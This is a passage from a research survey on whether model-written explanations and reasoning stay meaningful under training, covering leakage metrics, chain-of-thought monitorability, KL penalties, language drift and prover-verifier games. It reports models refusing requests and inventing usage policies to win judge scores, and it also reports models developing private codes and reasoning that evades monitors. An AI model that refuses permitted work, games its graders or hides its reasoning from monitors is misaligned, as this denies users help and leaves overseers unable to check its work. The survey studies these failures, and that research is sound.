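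Human explanations scored 14.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 4.3 on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The best generator scored 10.3 on CommonsenseQA and 6.7 on SNLI. The scores depend on the simulator. When RoBERTa replaced T5, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell to −1.1. Three of the researchers also took the simulator's role for 600 examples. They judged that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 had classed as non-leaking did leak.

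The researchers then trained generators to write explanations that helped the simulator, with a penalty when the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone. They trained the generator and simulator together, and the generator also kept learning from human explanations. When they trained with gradients through a continuous approximation of word choice, leakage for one generator on CommonsenseQA fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. LAS improved in three of four cases, but only one change was statistically significant, from −15.8 to −10.1 on SNLI. Even this gain is doubtful, because three random seeds without the extra training scored −15.8, −5.6 and −4.7, so the improved generator still did worse than two of them. Policy-gradient training was unstable.

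### When almost every explanation leaks

Weighting the two groups equally makes LAS unreliable when one group is tiny. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, and that it can be high if all but one do. Suppose 999 explanations state the output and raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 100%. The gain on the one remaining example can be −100, 0 or 100 points, so that example alone determines whether LAS is −30, 20 or 70 points.

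Later tests found the problem in practice. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) gave one generator the full input and another only the label. The label-only generator could not have explained anything about the particular example, yet its explanations had the higher LAS, 0.068 compared with 0.047. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared lists of relevant facts with sentences that only restated the question and its answer. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the restatements scored higher than the facts, 0.131 compared with 0.024.

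An earlier metric, *REV* (2022), is meant to measure only the information that an explanation adds to such a restatement. But the restatement already contains the answer, so the explanation can add almost nothing. In Jiang and colleagues' test, REV gave −0.038 to the lists of facts and 0.147 to a sentence that just stated the answer.

One method tries to stop explanations from scoring well just by leaking the answer. A small model that reads only the explanations finds the words that give away the answer. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, and an evaluator trains on all the versions with a penalty for relying on the parts that change. The score is the increase in the correct answer's log-probability compared with a model that sees only the question. The facts alone scored 0.115, and adding a sentence with the answer raised this only to 0.119. The answer alone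 scored 0.038, compared with 0.673 without the removal steps.

The method's scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. The method does not check whether an explanation is true, and the small model it uses to look for leaks could miss a code spread thinly over many words.

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the leak in another way. Their student model sees explanations only during training and must then predict a teacher's outputs on new texts without them, so a label hidden in an explanation is no use at test time. Cetin and colleagues relied on the same principle when they compared fine-tuned students.

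One test used a deliberate code for film reviews, which marked the first tenth of a review's words if the teacher's verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A BERT student trained on 1,000 examples matched the teacher's verdict on 82.8% of new reviews when trained with the code as explanations, 91.5% when trained without explanations, and 93.9% when trained with the words the teacher's attention favoured.

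The result was less clear for a different student, a small recurrent network, which improved from 71.1% to 77.4% with the code. Randomly marked words gave 75.8%, so most of this gain probably came from the extra training task rather than from any content in the code. The test therefore needs a comparison with random explanations. It can also undervalue a hint that helps with one question but not with others.

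### Language models as simulators

Recent studies often use a general language model as the simulator, which avoids training one. Poché and colleagues tested this practice with four simulators of 8 to about 15 billion parameters and six text classification datasets. Each simulator first received a description of the task, usually with 20 example texts and a classifier's predictions for them. It then predicted the same classifier's output for 20 new texts. Some prompts also included explanations of the classifier's behaviour in the form of general concepts, important words or written rationales. The new texts came without explanations, unlike the questions in most of the experiments above.

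The classifier was wrong on half of the selected texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score about 0.5. Yet simulators given only the task description and the class names, with no information about the classifier, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, perhaps because the same texts mislead both.

Predictions from different prompts, including the one with no examples or explanations, agreed 77% to 90% of the time. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally added one to three points, and written rationales did not reliably help. The fourth, Llama 3.1, did worse with explanations.

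On IMDB film reviews, the simulators mostly solved the task instead of imitating the classifier. With only the task description, every simulator matched the correct label more than 90% of the time, but across all prompts they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. Explicitly telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

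Explanations helped most on sets of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's prior knowledge was less useful. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators rely mainly on their prior knowledge of the task. They note that this doesn't prove the simulators didn't use the explanations, since the explanations may have contained little new information.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" means the simulator has to learn what each label means, but it creates a different shortcut, because an explanation can score well just by revealing the class name. The researchers added a baseline whose "explanation" was only the real name of the predicted class. With visible class names, it scored within 0.002 of using no explanation. With anonymous labels, it beat the best of the other concept-based methods by 0.022 and the version without explanations by 0.138.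 Yet it revealed only that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", for example, and nothing about how the classifier recognised surgeons. Anonymising the explanations too would not fully solve this, because a synonym or a description could also reveal the class.

Poché and colleagues recommend that evaluations

- include many of the classifier's errors
- include a baseline that only leaks the label
- use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report each separately
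- use enough random seeds and report the size of effects as well as their significance
- choose new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from prior knowledge.

None of the simulators reasoned before answering, and all were small by current standards. A stronger model might follow explanations better, but it would also answer more questions correctly without them.

### How much the text reveals about the output

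Information measures replace the pass-or-fail tests with a quantity. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use $I(O;Z\mid X)$, the information that the reasoning text $Z$ gives about the output $O$ beyond what the question $X$ gives. To estimate it, they sample $K$ texts for a question and calculate, for the output $o_i$ that followed text $z_i$,

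$$\hat I_i=\log q_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_k).$$

This estimate is a swap test in logarithmic form, except that the texts all come from attempts at the same question. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own text and 0.1 after the only other text. The average is 0.5, so the estimate is $\ln 0.9-\ln 0.5=0.59$ nats. With fixed filler, the two probabilities are equal, so the estimate is zero. The estimate does not distinguish an explanation from a private code, since either can score 0.59.

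A low value does not always mean the text is useless. If the model writes sixteen sound explanations for the milk question and answers "fridge" after each with near certainty, the estimate is close to zero because the answer never varies.

Anwar and colleagues studied when a second model, a monitor, can use the reasoning to detect a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They prove that reading the reasoning raises the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$, where $Y$ is the property. With 0.005 nats of information about the property, the gain can't exceed ten percentage points. If the text contains no information about the output, it can't help the monitor. Even if it does contain some, it may not help, because the information may concern another feature of the output or be in a form the monitor can't read.

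They tracked this measure while training models to earn a task reward and also to look innocent to a monitor. On a programming task and a mathematics task, its estimated value fell along with the monitor's accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87, so it gave a useful warning. On a third task, translating mathematics into formal code, the correlation was −0.1, and the measure gave almost no warning.

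Copying the output into the text can also raise the measure. In a stress test, the researchers rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for a high estimate. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its texts contained the answer at least twice, compared with 55.1% when the prompt revealed that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The estimate rose only from 0.051 to 0.064, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference. Copying raises the estimate little when the other attempts lead to the same answer.

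*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) divides the information more finely. For each step, it distinguishes between information from the earlier statements that support the step and information from elsewhere in the preceding text, which it counts as unfaithful. It also separates steps that lead to the answer from steps that don't. A private code should appear in the unfaithful part, provided that the researcher has identified the supporting statements correctly.

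Other measures compare how much the answer depends on the text and on the question. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) set three conditions for faithful reasoning. The text should be enough to determine the answer, the question should add little once the text is known, and changing the text should change the answer. They test the first condition by measuring how uncertain an outside model is about the answer after reading only the text. Text written in a code fails this test because the outside model can't read it, but text that just copies the answer passes perfectly.

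One test of the measures used two models and science questions with a suggested answer in the prompt, keeping only the cases where the suggestion changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether each model acknowledged this influence in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B did so in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%, so a good measure should rank Qwen higher.

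The outside model's uncertainty and a gradient-based measure both ranked the two models correctly. The gradient-based measure estimates how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the text and in the question. Blanking the text gave the wrong order, since Qwen's answers changed less than DeepSeek's. The blanking test is risky to rely on alone, because a model may describe its reasons openly and still be able to answer without the description. But with only two models to rank, a random guess would be right half the time.

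## Remedies that change the objective, the starting point or the predictor

Tests can expose a shortcut after training, but preventing one requires changing the generator's reward, the text it starts from, or the predictor that scores its output. The most common change is to add a KL penalty, whose exact effect follows from a short derivation.

### What a KL penalty permits

For a single question, a generator that writes text $z$ with probability $p(z)$ has the objective

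$$J(p)=\sum_z p(z)R(z)-\beta\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{p_0(z)},$$

where $p_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The derivation in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) moves the reward inside the logarithm by writing $R(z)$ as $\beta\log e^{R(z)/\beta}$:

$$J(p)=\beta\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p_0(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}}{p(z)}.$$

The numerator doesn't generally sum to 1 over all texts, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives one:

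$$p^*(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta},\qquad J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The generator can't change $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $p=p^*$. The best generator is therefore $p^*$. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, compares two outputs under this optimum, and $Z$ then cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(z_1)}{p^*(z_2)}=\frac{p_0(z_1)}{p_0(z_2)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(z_1)-R(z_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

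Suppose the reference model starts a text with a stock prefix with probability $e^{-12}$, about six times in a million. If the generator always writes the prefix and then continues as the reference model would, the divergence is 12 nats, all from the prefix. The penalty is $12\beta$, which is 0.012 at $\beta=0.001$ and 1.2 at $\beta=0.1$. The filler in the earlier example gained 0.14 nats, so writing it improves the objective at the lower weight but not at the higher one.

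The higher weight also suppresses useful text. A hint that is just as unusual as the filler might raise the correct answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.70, a gain of 0.56 nats, but at $\beta=0.1$ the best generator would write it only about once in 600 texts. A weight between 0.012 and 0.047 would allow the hint and suppress the filler. But if the filler were a more ordinary phrase, with a reference probability of $e^{-3}$ (about 5%), it would become worthwhile at the same weight as the hint, and no choice of $\beta$ would separate them.

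The penalty also stops the generator from collapsing onto a single top-scoring text, which Korbak and colleagues say would otherwise happen even with a perfect reward. But the penalty doesn't correct a reward that favours the wrong text.

Experiments show the same trade-off. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty limits the trained model to roughly the quality of its reference, while a weak one leaves room for exploits. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made exploits rarer than they were among the starting model's accepted answers, but a penalty weight of 0.3 undid this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained generators against language-model judges and left the penalty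 out by default because they didn't find that it improved performance.

A tiny penalty can still help with other problems. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. Developers of reasoning models sometimes omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. Its reward comes from a fixed rule that checks only the final answer, so the generator has no learned grader to exploit, but its reasoning is unconstrained.

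### Length penalties that made reasoning collapse

Rewarding length does not always prevent text collapse. The visual reasoning project tried a length reward after some responses left the space for reasoning empty, and some later responses earned it by adding extra empty reasoning sections.

Penalizing long text applies the opposite pressure. It should discourage padding, and it saves computation. But in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that it can destroy the reasoning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling 16 attempts per problem. Correct answers earned a bonus for brevity in every run, but the runs differed in how strongly the reward also depended on the length of wrong answers. The table gives results on MATH-500 after 1,200 steps.

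| Length weight for wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

A weight of 0.01 on the length term did about as much damage as a weight of 0.1. GRPO's reward scaling may explain this. When all 16 attempts are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels the weight. Lee, Lee and colleagues say the resulting training signal can grow without limit, but in a group of 16 it can't exceed about 3.9. The explanation only requires that the signal not shrink with the weight.

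The cause is less certain than the collapse. The reward formula printed in the paper for these runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, which contradicts the paper's explanation. One of the two runs with no length term for wrong answers also collapsed, and all the runs used the same small model.

The paper's own method gives the brevity bonus only to correct answers, measures length against a recent average, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

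### Language drift between cooperating models

A generator that starts out writing readable text can lose reward by abandoning it, but this protection can weaken during training. Researchers who train pairs of dialogue or translation models on task success have long seen the models move away from ordinary language, which they call language drift.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained negotiation models on 5,808 human dialogues about dividing books, hats and balls. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models against each other to win more valuable items. When both models updated their weights, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one model's weights and gave the other a supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

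The trained negotiator's language stayed close to human language, but its advantage over the fixed partner didn't carry over to people. It averaged 7.1 points to the fixed partner's 4.2, but 4.3 to people's 5.0. Its score against people had been 4.7 before this training, and it fell partly because fewer negotiations ended in agreement.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a task much closer to the training described here. One model translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates the English into German. The first model's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption, so the English is intermediate text and the German is the answer being scored. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, so a falling English score indicates drift.

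| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Joint training | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Joint, with Wikipedia language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Joint, with Wikipedia language model and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Joint, with caption language model | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Joint, with caption language model and images | 26.2 | 27.9 |

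Plain joint training improved the German but made the English much worse. One pair of models came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so this is an unusually clear example of a private code.

The first remedy added the English text's log-probability under a separate language model to the reward. This makes the text more fluent but doesn't tie it to the right meaning. Lee, Cho and Kiela give the example of a sentence about democracy being used to mean two elephants and a lion. The second remedy, visual grounding, rewarded text that let an image-matching model pick out the captioned picture. When the researchers used both remedies, they saw no swapped words like "punk".

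Grounding alone raised the English score only from 12.4 to 14.2. A language model trained on captions helped more than a Wikipedia model combined with images, so the choice of reference text mattered. The constraints also raised the German score here, so making text readable doesn't always reduce accuracy. But grounding requires matching images, and many explanations describe nothing a picture could show.

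### Relearning the language at intervals

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested a remedy in the same translation game that needs neither images nor fresh human text. They copy the current generator, train the copy on the task for a while, and have it translate a new batch of captions. The original generator then learns to imitate these translations for a limited number of steps and becomes the starting point for the next round. In brief training, a generator learns regular patterns more readily than oddities, so this step should filter out some of the drift.

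Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score unchanged. When Lu and colleagues switched from iterated learning to ordinary training partway through, the English score fell sharply, so iterated learning preserves the English score only while it continues.

They also compared iterated learning with mixing human translations into every update. A small share of human text gave nearly the same German score but didn't prevent drift. Larger shares stopped the drift, but the German score was up to 3.6 points lower than with iterated learning. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), found that mixing could collapse late in training and that iterated learning fitted human text less well. The paper combined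 the two methods.

Iterated learning made the English more fluent, but an image-matching model was no better at finding the right picture from it. A consistent substitution such as "punk" for "child" is also easy to imitate, so it could survive the cycle.

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) used the reward to choose among samples from a general language model. In an image-description game, this worked better with human partners than the other methods they tried. Every sample is ordinary text, but the choice among samples could still carry a signal.

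### Whether drift is the price of a higher reward

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study language drift in models that reason before answering. They prove that training only with a reward for correct answers allows unlimited drift in the reasoning, while supervised training on example reasoning keeps drift below a finite bound. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the achievable reward, and conclude that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance.

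That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the divergence between human text and the model's output, including the answer. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that always answers correctly has infinite drift under this definition, even if its reasoning is in flawless English. They acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the effect, but reply that human-like reasoning would usually be wrong on problems too hard for people, so a model that answers correctly must either write differently or use the words in a new sense. However, writing differently could mean writing a better argument in ordinary words. They haven't tested the theorem experimentally.

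They tested a narrower question. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, either on worked solutions or by rewarding correct answers, and had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training, even when the two versions of the model were about equally accurate. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

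Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller therefore suggest that drift arises when a model has to learn something new. Results from three small models can't establish this, but they are consistent with the earlier result that policy gradient tends to find solutions close to the starting model when such solutions exist.

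*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) checks meanings directly by having agents compare how they apply each word to shared events, then use only the words on which they agree closely enough. This reduced disagreement by 51% in fine-tuned language models. However, two agents that both used "punk" for "child" would pass this test, because it compares the agents only with each other.

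### Training the predictor to need the text

The remaining remedies change the predictor and leave the generator's objective as it is. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trains the predictor to be less confident when its explanations are missing or damaged, to keep it from ignoring them. A fixed 20-billion-parameter language model writes an explanation for each answer choice, so the set of explanations doesn't single out one answer in advance. The predictor, a small T5 model, takes these explanations as input and scores the choices.

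In training, the small model sometimes receives explanations that it can't read or in which random words replace 30% of the originals. It then has to match a softened target,

$$Q'(a)=(1-\epsilon)\,Q(a)+\frac{\epsilon}{n},$$

where $Q(a)$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and $n$ is the number of choices. With five choices and $\epsilon=0.5$, for example, the target is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.1 for each of the rest.

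Compared with ordinary training on the same explanations, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 59.5% to 61.7%, and the leakage-adjusted score rose from 18.8 to 24.2. Most of the gain in the leakage-adjusted score came from replacing words. Hiding the explanations without also scrambling them lowered that score to 17.4.

The predictor still depended only weakly on the content of the explanations. Wang and colleagues replaced each question with a randomly chosen one, kept the original answer choices, and generated explanations, which they then gave to the predictor with the original question. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 after ordinary training. The explanations still discussed the original answer choices, which may have limited the drop, but most correct answers evidently didn't require a relevant explanation.

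The generator was fixed, so it couldn't develop a code. If it had also been trained, a predictor that relied more on the text would have made both codes and explanations more useful.

### More than one predictor

A generator gains less from a shortcut that works on only one predictor if it is trained to help several. Suppose a phrase exploits a quirk in one of four fixed predictors, raising that predictor's score by 0.14 nats and leaving the others unchanged. The gain averaged over all four is 0.035 nats, while a hint that helps them all equally keeps its full gain. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues' question rewriter, described earlier, did better when it trained with solvers of three sizes rather than one.

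Lu and colleagues also describe dialogue research that used a population of agents to keep any pair from drifting away from the common language. Sullivan and Koller's results suggest why this could work. Separate reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were less able to follow each other's reasoning than separate supervised runs were, so each reward-trained run seems to have drifted in its own direction.

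Predictors that train together for long enough could still all learn the same code. If some of them were repeatedly replaced with fresh copies, each new copy would have to learn the code from scratch. Neither training several predictors together nor replacing some of them discourages the generator from copying answers into its text, because every predictor can use a copied answer.

### A weaker reader and a dishonest writer

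Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, make the reader weaker than the writer. The reader, called the verifier, is a small model that estimates whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem is correct. The writer, called the prover, is a larger model that earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The researchers alternate between training the verifier on solutions from all rounds so far and training the prover against it.

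The sneaky role keeps shortcuts from earning reward. If a comma came to mean "this solution is correct", the sneaky prover could use the comma too, and the verifier would learn to disregard it. Stock phrases and bare answers fail for the same reason. The verifier's weakness matters because a strong verifier could solve the problem itself and accept a bare answer, while a weak one needs steps it can check.

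Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to judge them. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but training only for correct answers produced accurate solutions that people found hard to check.

The method lowers accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy with the method, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Their remedy is to first train a solver only to answer correctly, then have a separate translator rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. The translator is penalised if it changes the answer.

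In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter writer, the translator kept 56.9% accuracy, against the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They note that the original game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. A translation can preserve the answer without showing how the solver reached it, so this approach suits checking answers better than inspecting a model's reasoning.

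The table compares the remedies by the failures they address.

| Remedy | Works against | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Codes and filler in unusual wording, some text collapse | Ignored text, copied answers, codes in ordinary word choices | Suppresses useful changes |
| Length reward | Text collapse | Padding and all other forms | Can lower the answer score |
| Readable starting text | Codes that look like gibberish | Copied answers, ignored text, later drift | Example texts |
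| Visual grounding | Codes that change word meanings | Anything a picture can't show | Matching images |
| Periodic relearning | Irregular codes | Consistent codes, copied answers | Repeated training |
| Lower confidence without text | Ignored text | Codes, copied answers | Extra predictor training |
| Several or changing predictors | Codes and filler that suit one predictor | Copied answers, shared quirks | More computation |
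| Weak verifier and sneaky prover | Codes, filler, bare answers | Errors too subtle for the verifier | Accuracy, known answers |

### Whether people have to judge the text

All these remedies are meant to keep text meaningful without having anyone read it during training. Lu and colleagues say training would ideally include people, but that this would take too many interactions and be hard to reproduce. Kirchner and colleagues regard small verifiers as a cheaper substitute for people, and their experiment is the best evidence that constraints on models can be enough. No one rated the prover's solutions during the game, yet the solutions became easier for people to check, a transfer that Kirchner and colleagues found surprising.

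The best counterevidence comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a small judge that reasons before scoring. They then had the Llama model's answers scored by gpt-oss-120b, the much larger model whose scores the judge had learned to reproduce. It gave them very high scores. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare its refusal appropriate.

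The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of a public benchmark, where the generator won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judges' instructions already included safeguards against manipulative answers. A second model judge would not necessarily have helped, since the same strategy worked on both of these judges. However, both are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses.

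Differences between the two experiments may explain the results. Mathematics problems have known answers, so Kirchner and colleagues could train the verifier on solutions they knew were wrong. Creative writing has no known answers to check against, and the small judge stayed fixed while the generator searched for its weaknesses. Constraints on models therefore look most promising where developers can verify answers independently and keep retraining the reader.

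Even then, people were needed outside the training loop. The provers and translators all began with human-written text, and only a test with human readers could show that the verifier's preferences matched theirs. But human judgement also has limits, since people became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as it trained, even though its reward never involved people.
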